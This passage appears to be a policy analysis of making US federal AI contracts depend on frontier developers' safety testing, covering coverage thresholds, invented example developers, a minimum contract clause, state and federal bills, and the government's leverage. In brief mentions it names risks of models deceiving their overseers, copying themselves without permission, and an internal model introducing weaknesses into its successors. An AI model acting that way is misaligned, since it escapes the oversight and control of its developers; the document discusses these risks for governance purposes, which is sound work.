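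The comparison holds best for protecting model weights, because developers guard them with many of the same measures that defense contractors use for drawings. Even for weights, the standards are incomplete. A contractor can often keep drawings on an isolated system, but a developer has to run its weights on thousands of chips to serve customers, and hostile governments have unusually strong reasons to want the weights. Mitch and colleagues describe a mandatory AI security regime that bases its requirements on NIST standards "if developed".

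## Which developers would a mandate cover, and what would it demand of them?

The most detailed plan for tying federal contracts to the safety of frontier models came from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). In a May 11 letter, it urged President Trump to make large developers pass a government evaluation before they could receive federal contracts. News reports had said the White House planned to screen models before release. Godoy writes in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that Anthropic had also just built Mythos, a model that could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker.

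### ARI's letter and its later blueprint

ARI would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. It would count affiliated companies together, so a developer couldn't avoid the mandate by moving its training to a subsidiary. ARI prefers to base coverage on the developer rather than the model because a model's abilities also depend on "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

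The evaluation would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. ARI suggests considering other risks, such as models that deceive their overseers or copy themselves without permission. NIST and CAISI would write the test methods, and CAISI would at least act as technical adviser. To get a federal contract, a developer would have to complete the evaluation and receive "a greenlight for release".

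The letter doesn't say what score earns a greenlight or which official gives it. It's also unclear whether a failure would exclude one model or the whole company. Godoy reads the proposal as a condition on companies. On that reading, if a developer's newest model failed, the benefits agency might be unable to renew its contract for an older chatbot that had passed. It would be better to clear models one at a time and keep company-wide conditions for matters that don't depend on the product, such as the security of model weights.

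Three weeks later, Executive Order 14409 made early government access voluntary. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) adds that earlier drafts had allowed 90 days of access instead of 30.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law that would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This test drops the revenue threshold and requires developers to meet both conditions instead of either one. The blueprint would require each developer to publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. Government examiners would check whether each developer followed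 its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

The blueprint relies on penalties and emergency powers rather than a procurement condition. Congress can create those penalties and powers, but a president acting alone has mainly contracts to work with and may not be able to use even those to impose a company-wide condition. The blueprint also covers models that a developer uses only internally, which would be hard to reach through a contract because the government isn't buying them.

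Other procurement proposals would require less of developers. The FedRAMP-style scheme that Mitch and colleagues outlined would authorise developers only on security. The Moran-Warner bill covered AI suppliers of every size, but required them only to act consistently with NIST's voluntary framework. ARI's letter is unusual in proposing that contracts depend on the result of a test for dangerous capabilities.

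### Four ways to draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know which rules will apply.

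A compute threshold is less attractive if the best models fall below it. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic may still be a "frontier developer" under SB 53, because one training run above the threshold is enough and Kaplan said only that "most" models fell below it. But SB 53's main duties apply to frontier models, so the law wouldn't require a safety report for a record-setting Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic could publish one anyway, as it has for earlier models.

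Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would help only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, developers could match a 10^26 model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The European Commission can respond by changing the threshold or by designating a model below it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that also uses 10^26, would let the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it, even though the official would have to consider efficiency gains, which are a reason to lower it.

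Efficiency gains are less likely to bring a developer under a spending threshold, because developers often spend the savings on more training. ARI's $100 million threshold also counts all of a developer's frontier training, not just its largest run. But the letter doesn't define "frontier model training", so a developer that spent $120 million could call $30 million of it research and fall below the threshold. The revenue test has a similar gap because it applies only to "frontier model developers", which the letter also doesn't define.

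Measured capability is the criterion closest to the actual concern. Draft bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and the score depends on how hard the testers try. The phrase "could be modified" might also cover many ordinary models.

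A mandate could also depend on how an agency uses the model, as OMB's rules for high-impact AI do, but it would then exclude very capable models used for routine work.

### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies sell to the benefits agency. Alder is an efficient market leader, Birch is a struggling competitor that trains large but mediocre models, and Cedar is a start-up that fine-tunes another company's open-weight model to find software flaws.

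| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^24, added to a model that took 2 × 10^25 |
| Training compute bought in 12 months | $400 million | $250 million | $2 million |
| Annual AI revenue | $6 billion | $80 million | $15 million |
| Hard hacking exercises solved | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| What the agency uses it for | Newsletter grammar | Deciding claims | Checking its own code |

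The rules would cover them as follows. The capability line is invented too, at half of the hacking exercises.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53: 10^26 | No | Yes, with lighter duties | No |
| ARI in May: $100 million spent or $500 million earned | Yes | Yes | No |
| ARI in August: 10^26 and $100 million spent | No | Yes | No |
| Capability: 50% of exercises | Yes | No | Yes |
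| High-impact use | No | Yes | No |

SB 53 and ARI's August test would cover only Birch, whose model is the least useful to a hacker. Birch would face only SB 53's lighter duties, because the strictest apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. ARI's May test does better because it covers Alder. None of the compute or money tests covers Cedar, although its product is nearly as good at hacking as Alder's.

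The example was chosen to be difficult for compute thresholds, and a single training run above 10^26 operations would bring Alder under SB 53. It still suggests that a mandate needs two tests. The first, ARI's spending test, could identify most frontier developers in advance and with little effort. The second could let CAISI add a model by name if evaluations showed that it was as dangerous as those developers' models, which would cover Cedar without burdening every start-up. OMB's rules for high-impact uses would still apply to Birch's claims tool, whichever test the mandate used.

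### Open weights, resellers and fine-tuned versions

An eligibility condition is weakest for open-weight models. An agency can download one for free, so there may be no purchase for the condition to apply to. A foreign developer that never sells to the federal government also loses nothing by being ineligible. The mandate would therefore have to bar agencies and their suppliers from using a covered model in federal work unless the model had passed the tests. If the developer wouldn't cooperate, an integrator could pay for the evaluation.

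Developers also have to test a model before releasing its weights, because they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That assessment should include versions that testers have fine-tuned to remove the model's refusals, since someone else will probably do the same within days of release.

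The simplest method for a reseller is a public list of model versions. The reseller would state which model and version its product contains, and the contracting officer would check that version against the list before the award, much as officers already check whether a bidder is debarred. The reseller wouldn't have to promise anything about how the developer trained the model, but it would be responsible for any false statement about what its product contains.

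It is harder to decide how a mandate should treat fine-tuned models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takon the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cedar used 5%. That rule protects small companies from heavy duties, but compute is a poor measure of risk because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove refusals or add a dangerous skill. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, but it is unclear whether a start-up becomes a frontier developer by slightly adjusting someone else's 10^26 model. A purchasing rule could base its testing requirements on the purpose of the modification. A version fine-tuned on benefits law could rely on the original model's tests, while one that is better at hacking or refuses less would need new ones.

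### What a minimum clause could contain

A minimum clause for covered developers could have six parts:

- Risk framework: the developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what result would make it add safeguards or withhold a model, and who makes that decision. It explains any significant change within 30 days.
- Pre-release testing: before releasing a model, the developer tests it for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, both with its safeguards on and with them reduced. It gives CAISI the results and enough access to repeat the tests.
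- Weight security: the developer restricts and logs access to its unreleased weights, and hires outsiders once a year to try to steal them.
- Incident reporting: the developer tells CAISI within 72 hours of discovering a theft of weights, a loss of control over a model or serious harm, even if the incident involved only the public version.
- Outside verification: an assessor with no financial stake in the developer checks each year whether it did all this, and sends the report directly to CAISI.
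- Waiver: the head of an agency may buy from a developer that falls short, for one named purchase and at most 180 days, after recording the reason and the precautions in writing. Congress gets a copy.

This is less than ARI's letter asked for, because the government wouldn't approve each release. The developer would set its own limits and have to keep to them. It could set lenient ones, but government approval would require an agreed passing score, and most dangerous capabilities don't have one yet. The clause could start with the developer's own limits and add federal minimums as CAISI develops them.

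The law already requires much of what's on the list. The SB 53 column below describes the duties of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act isn't law, and its column describes the bill as introduced in July.

| Part | SB 53 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Required and public | Risk assessment required; publishing a framework isn't | Required and public, with federal minimum contents |
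| Pre-release testing | Developer chooses the tests and publishes a summary | Evaluation required, including adversarial testing | Developer publishes its risk assessments |
| Weight security | Developer must follow the measures it publishes | Adequate protection required | Part of the framework |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay | Required |
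| Outside verification | No audit; developer discloses its use of outside evaluators | AI Office may evaluate | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |

These laws have no real equivalent to the waiver because they don't depend on a purchase. A federal clause could accept the framework that a developer already publishes in California, which would avoid duplicate paperwork. It would mainly add specified tests, a federal recipient for the results and an outside audit.

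Developers have already promised part of the last item. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, but a contract clause could set one.

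### Contracts beside general laws

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

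Congress has not passed an equivalent. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to House committees. The bill would require every frontier developer to publish safety information about new models and report critical incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a framework and an annual audit. For developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation would also continually assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

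The bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an exception for state purchasing rules, so California could still have asked for a stricter audit in its own contracts had the bill passed in that form. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the limit on states and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

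Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), neither the new version nor two rival proposals would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the draft as a minimum that states could exceed. None of the three had become law by early December, and because this Congress ends on January 3, their sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

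Any of these bills would also bind developers with no interest in federal sales, but contracts can be faster. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, while GSA took about seven months to turn its first draft clause into binding text. Contracts can also cover an agency's dangerous but legal use of a model, which would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's main protections because the July text excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

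## Would a mandate make the most powerful models safer?

A mandate would probably make frontier developers test their models more consistently and tell the government more about the results. It is less likely to make a developer hold back a profitable model, because federal customers account for only a small share of a leading developer's revenue.

### Do voluntary promises hold?

The main argument for a mandate is that developers drop safety promises when rivals threaten to overtake them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have recently weakened or sidestepped their safety promises. The group is campaigning for binding rules, so its claim needs checking. The claim is right about Anthropic, partly right about OpenAI, and harder to judge for Google.

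Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of those recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

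The policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. The other is when all its competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. If Anthropic has no clear lead and even one competitor lacks strong safety measures, the policy doesn't require a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

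OpenAI updated its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The company may now adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This clause allows OpenAI to relax its commitments, but that doesn't mean it has done so. Fortune (2025) reported that the update also made tests for spreading disinformation voluntary.

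The best-known complaint about Google is that it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, weeks before publishing a model card. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on its significant public releases, but it called this version experimental, which looks more like working around the promise than abandoning it.

Companies made these changes partly for reasons other than competition. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic (2026) explained its February rewrite partly by saying that test results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low,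 but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

A mandate could make this pressure worse. If a developer would lose its federal contracts when a model crossed a danger threshold, its staff would have another reason to conclude that the model fell just short. Someone outside the company would have to make that judgment, and would face the same ambiguous results.

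Voluntary policies have also achieved more than ARI's summary suggests. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic built filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

Developers have also shelved or delayed models in 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted Anthropic's stock market prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as meaning that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed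 training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

These decisions show that competition hasn't removed all restraint, but they were small. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both companies could have decided otherwise without breaking a rule.

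A mandate would fix that only if it included a minimum standard that developers can't change. The minimum clause sketched earlier lets each developer set its own limits. It wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's February rewrite, because the company published and explained the change. Laws of this kind do get developers to write safety documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

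Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. This supports outside standards, but not necessarily purchasing rules, which bind only the developers that want to sell to the government.

### One rule for every agency

A uniform rule would also stop vendors from avoiding one agency's requirements by selling to others. If only the benefits agency insists on 3,000 leak tests, a vendor can refuse and sell to other agencies instead. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* counts 28 federal agencies with AI contracts in 2026, so the vendor would have 27 other potential customers.

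A careful vendor can also lose on price. Suppose two firms can each supply the chatbot for $4 million, and one adds $200,000 to its bid for testing. An agency that can't tell which chatbot is safer may well choose the cheaper one. If every bidder has to run the tests, the careful firm is no longer at a disadvantage.

That argument works well for integrators, who have to test each customer's system separately. It is weaker for frontier developers, who can test an underlying model once and spread the cost over millions of customers. These developers compete mainly on what their models can do and how soon they release them. A rule would therefore protect a careful developer only if its rivals also had to wait for test results.

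The usual objection is that a legal minimum becomes the most that anyone does. OpenAI's policies give some sign of how this could happen. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). This document is narrower than the company's separate Preparedness Framework, which still includes practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models released outside the company, and to internal ones only "in some cases". Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties.

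So far, legal minimums haven't stopped either company from promising more. But if competition became fiercer, they could cut their voluntary practices without breaking the law. A government certificate might make that easier by reassuring customers who would otherwise object.

The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) tries to prevent this with federal standards that can be raised but never lowered. If one developer shows that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator can require it of everyone. In ARI's words, "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it." A developer might hesitate to demonstrate an expensive safeguard that could then become compulsory. But a developer that already had the safeguard would benefit when its rivals had to pay for it too. Agencies could add a simpler incentive by giving bidders credit for exceeding the minimum.

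### Would the public get the safer version?

Government demand has sometimes changed products for everyone. In 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a voluntary energy-saving standard that was then a year old. Within a few years most new personal computers met it. Manufacturers had already begun to adopt the standard, but federal buying gave them another reason to put power-saving features in every machine.

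Construction also provides more systematic evidence. In a 2014 study, the economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel compared California cities that adopted green standards for their own buildings with similar cities that didn't. They found that private developers sought green certification more often in the cities with standards, and that local building professionals there had invested in the necessary expertise.

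Amazon and Microsoft met federal security requirements for cloud computing partly by building separate regions for government customers, while most other customers stayed on the ordinary service. AI developers can likewise build separate models for government. Anthropic says it was the first frontier company to provide custom models for national security customers. Its Claude Gov models have fewer restrictions than its public ones, but a developer could also make a government version with more safeguards than its public one.

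Whether it would do so depends largely on what a separate version costs:

| Requirement | Can the developer limit it to the government's copy? | Likely benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the underlying model for dangerous capabilities | Not easily, because both versions share that model | High if the developer acts on the results |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Not easily, because the public version's weights are nearly as useful to a thief | High |
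| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, with some extra training | Uncertain |
| Filtering answers, keeping logs and controlling access | Yes, cheaply | Low |

A filter that stops the benefits chatbot from leaking applicants' records would therefore do little for anyone else. A rule meant to protect the hospital from hackers should apply to the underlying model and explicitly include the version sold to the public.

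### How much leverage does the government have?

IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts federal AI obligations, the money agencies have legally committed, at $7.2 billion in 2026, up from $675 million in 2024. The potential value of the contracts, if agencies used every option, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. Brookings attributes about $90 billion of that to the Defense Department, so civilian agencies have little to bargain with on their own.

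These totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found $5.6 billion in obligations over three years, with growth of only 6%. Neither count shows how much money reached frontier developers. Gregory Dawson, one of the researchers behind the higher growth figures, describes the government as "still in the experimental phase of AI" (Morrow, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, 2026).

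Some of the most visible deals bring AI companies almost no revenue. Through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates prices for all agencies, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year's access for $1 per agency in 2025. Google charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. If all 441 federal agencies counted by Brookings had taken OpenAI's offer, the company would have earned $441.

The Defense Department's awards that summer were much larger, with ceilings of $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's award covered two years, so it could have averaged at most $100 million a year.

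Public-sector business is now a small part of Anthropic's revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In March, before the effects of its dispute with the Pentagon were clear, the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The table multiplies quarterly revenue by four to get a yearly rate.

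| Government revenue | Amount per year | Anthropic's total revenue per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense award at its ceiling, third quarter of 2025 | $100 million | $5.6 billion | 1.8% |
| The same award, third quarter of 2026 | $100 million | $68 billion | 0.15% |
| Public-sector revenue forecast in March 2026 | $500 million | $68 billion | 0.7% |

The last row may be too low, because it compares a spring forecast with autumn revenue. Nolan's growth figures imply first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion, or $19 billion a year, which would put the government's share at 2.6%. Public-sector business also quadrupled between December and January. A range of roughly 1% to 3% is therefore reasonable for Anthropic, although "public sector" may include customers other than federal agencies. Even if Anthropic received all $7.2 billion in federal AI obligations, they would make up only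 about 11% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Holding back a model can cost more than that share. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a delayed release cost it a tenth of such an increase, it would lose $540 million in one quarter, about as much as it expected from the public sector in a year. A developer that cared only about revenue would probably accept tests, audits and incident reports to keep its federal customers, but would give up those customers rather than accept a long delay.

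### Leverage that revenue doesn't measure

Developers may be offering the near-free licences in the hope that officials will come to depend on their products and pay full price later. Anthropic told the court in March that it expected public-sector business to reach multiple billions of dollars within five years.

The government can also affect a company's sales to other customers. Anthropic expected its dispute with the Pentagon to immediately cost it more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from defense contracts, but it feared losing billions, mostly from other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions stalled, and one financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract. A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival model, which Anthropic said eliminated more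 than $100 million in expected revenue.

These figures came from a company that was asking a court for help and had reason to emphasise the damage. They also reflect more than lost government sales, because Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the formal designation covered only customers' use of Claude in their defense contracts. An ordinary eligibility condition would put much less pressure on a developer than Hegseth's order did.

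Anthropic's business grew anyway, and Quartz reports that the number of clients spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February. Courts later blocked part of the government's campaign, so this growth doesn't show what the full measures would have cost. Anthropic still warned in its prospectus in October of "significant reputational harm" and of customers delaying purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

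Reputation can also work against the government. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, while Claude's downloads rose by 51% over the same weekend. Many consumers apparently sympathised with the company that had refused. They would be less likely to admire a company that had failed a credible safety test, since the result would be evidence about its product. A mandate would therefore give the government more leverage through published test results than through the contracts, provided the public trusted the tester.

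Access to classified work matters too. Anthropic's *Complaint* (2026) described Claude as the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems at the time. That gave the company experience and prestige that rivals wanted. Developers may also need the government's help with security. Anthropic cites RAND's conclusion that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The government could offer developers that help if they meet its conditions, and that help might be worth more to them than another $200 million.

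The government also has leverage over developers through its other contractors. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cites press reports that the Defense Department used Claude through a contract with Palantir, a software company. If a mandate applied to any model that contractors use for federal work, a developer that refused the mandate's terms could also lose those contractors as customers. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and others that depend on the department.

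None of this guarantees compliance. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Its expected public-sector revenue is in the same range, so a developer with strong convictions can afford to lose government contracts too.

### What a purchasing rule can't reach

Some of the most serious risks arise before a model is offered for sale. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A model that behaved badly inside the company could introduce weaknesses into its successors. The benefits agency would never have a contract for that internal model, and an eligibility condition that covered it would be harder to defend in court.

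Testing before release can also come too late. Unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) concluded from this that checks before release are "necessary but insufficient", and asked for incident reporting whether or not a developer has released the model. A contract could require such reporting from its signatories.

A developer that doesn't sell to the government can ignore a purchasing rule, whether it is a start-up that has never had a federal customer or an established company that decides the conditions cost too much. The companies most likely to leave the federal market are those that would find compliance hardest, and these may include the ones with the weakest safeguards. The federal government would then use safer models while the riskier ones remained on public sale.

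Foreign open-weight models are a larger gap. A criminal who wants to attack the hospital can download one and remove its refusals, whatever American developers promise. CAISI can at least test such models without their makers' cooperation. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and its research on significant security vulnerabilities. The government can use these results to keep a model out of its own systems and warn others about it, but it can't use a contract to make DeepSeek change the model.

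Safeguards on American models still have some value if those models are ahead of open ones, because they give hospitals time to repair weaknesses before an open model can find them. That benefit lasts only as long as the lead, so a mandate would do more good alongside help for the organisations that attackers are likely to target.

### How to tell whether a mandate worked

The clearest sign that a mandate was working would be a documented case in which a required test found a serious problem and the developer fixed it before release. If every model passed on the first attempt for several years, that could mean either that the models were safe or that the tests were too easy.

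The government should also measure the models that the public uses. Suppose that before the mandate, an expert needs 40 hours to get past a typical model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Two years later, getting past them takes 120 hours on models from developers covered by the mandate and 50 hours on models from other developers. That would be good evidence that the mandate made public models safer, especially if the two groups had been improving at similar rates beforehand. If only the government's versions had reached 120 hours, the mandate would have protected agencies without making the public versions safer.

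The comparison is imperfect because covered developers are likely to be larger and richer than the others. The government could improve it by introducing requirements in stages. It might start with requirements on cyberattacks, add requirements on biological weapons a year later, and then check whether safeguards against cyberattacks improved sooner.

Incident reports are harder to interpret because their number should rise at first, as developers begin to report thefts and near misses they previously kept quiet. Over time, serious incidents should become less common relative to how widely people use the models, and developers should discover them faster. A low count from the beginning would more likely mean that developers weren't looking for incidents or weren't reporting them.

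To find out whether a mandate had led developers to do only the minimum it requires, evaluators would need a record of what developers did voluntarily before it took effect. The Future of Life Institute's index could help because it tracks whether developers' frameworks include thresholds and independent audits. But better documents wouldn't be enough to show that models had become safer. Defense contractors' doubtful cybersecurity scores suggest that what companies report may not match what they do.

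## What would a mandate cost, and how could it be misused?

Two of the developers that a mandate would cover have asked for compulsory testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would require independent tests of models trained with more than 10^25 operations and would let the government block or delay a release that poses catastrophic risks.

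OpenAI's blueprint also proposes that agencies keep frontier systems off government devices until the systems have undergone "a recognized safety evaluation", and that agencies not buy products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. This rule would exclude individual models rather than whole companies, and it would require a model to be evaluated but wouldn't require it to pass.

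These proposals suggest that the leading developers can afford tests, but not that every developer can. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ people who run such tests, so a mandate would cost them less than it would cost a new rival.

### Who would pay?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint of the same name, describes the blueprint's evaluation and audit requirements as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. The burden on start-ups depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the blueprint leaves both open.

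Khan puts the public cost at about $100 million a year for CAISI, the amount implied by a draft House bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Running the tests takes comparatively little computing power. The expensive parts are specialists, whom AI companies pay more than the government does, and secure computers for classified work.

That sum covers everything CAISI would do, so it overstates the cost of evaluations alone, but it shows why it matters how developers divide the cost. If five developers split it equally, each would pay $20 million a year. That is about 0.3% of revenue for Alder and 25% for Birch, two invented developers. If each paid 0.3% of its revenue instead, Alder would pay $18 million and Birch $240,000.

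There is a precedent in medicine, where drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. The fee for an application that includes clinical data is now more than $4 million, but the agency can waive it for a small company's first application. CAISI could likewise waive the fee for a developer's first covered model. Paying the government also avoids the conflict of interest when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Khan doubts that the government needs private assessors at all, because there are only about five frontier developers.

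A threshold spares small firms only if prime contractors don't pass the same duties to them through flow-down clauses. Suppose Alder's chatbot reaches the benefits agency through a prime contractor, which hires a 12-person firm to design the screens. To be safe, the prime's lawyers copy the whole clause into the firm's contract. The firm must then promise that someone has tested the model for help with chemical weapons. It can't check that, and a reckless false statement could make it liable for triple damages. It may turn the work down, as small suppliers reportedly left military work over the cost of CMMC.

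The clause should therefore say that testing duties apply only to the developer. Other firms in the chain would name the model version they use, report any changes they make to it, and pass on incident reports.

Khan also warns that a ban on unevaluated models could effectively limit agencies to a short list of incumbents. To prevent that, CAISI would have to accept any developer that applies, including those below the threshold, and could not give priority to incumbents' models.

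### Would agencies be stuck with old models?

A purchasing rule delays only the government's access to new models. If CAISI took six months to evaluate a model that was already on public sale, criminals could use it against the benefits agency while the agency's security staff were still using an older one. The difference in ability between the two models can be large, as the jump in Cybench hacking scores during 2025 showed.

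From its first agreements to May 2026, CAISI completed about two evaluations a month. Five developers that each released one covered model a quarter would need 20 evaluations a year, which CAISI could probably manage at that pace. If every monthly update counted as a new model, they would need 60. OpenAI's request for clear thresholds for re-evaluation is therefore reasonable. CAISI could run a short screening test on each update and repeat the full evaluation only if the model refused less often or had become much better at dangerous tasks.

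There are several ways to keep a slow evaluation from holding up a purchase:

| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | An agency head allows one purchase of an unevaluated model | Waivers can become the normal route |
| Provisional approval | Agencies use the model for a limited time while CAISI tests it | Staff may come to depend on a model that then fails |
| Automatic approval | The model counts as cleared if CAISI misses its deadline | CAISI's backlog decides which models escape testing |
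| Reusable approval | One evaluation serves every agency | One mistake affects every agency |

OpenAI favours a form of automatic approval for public releases. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release its model without penalty. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

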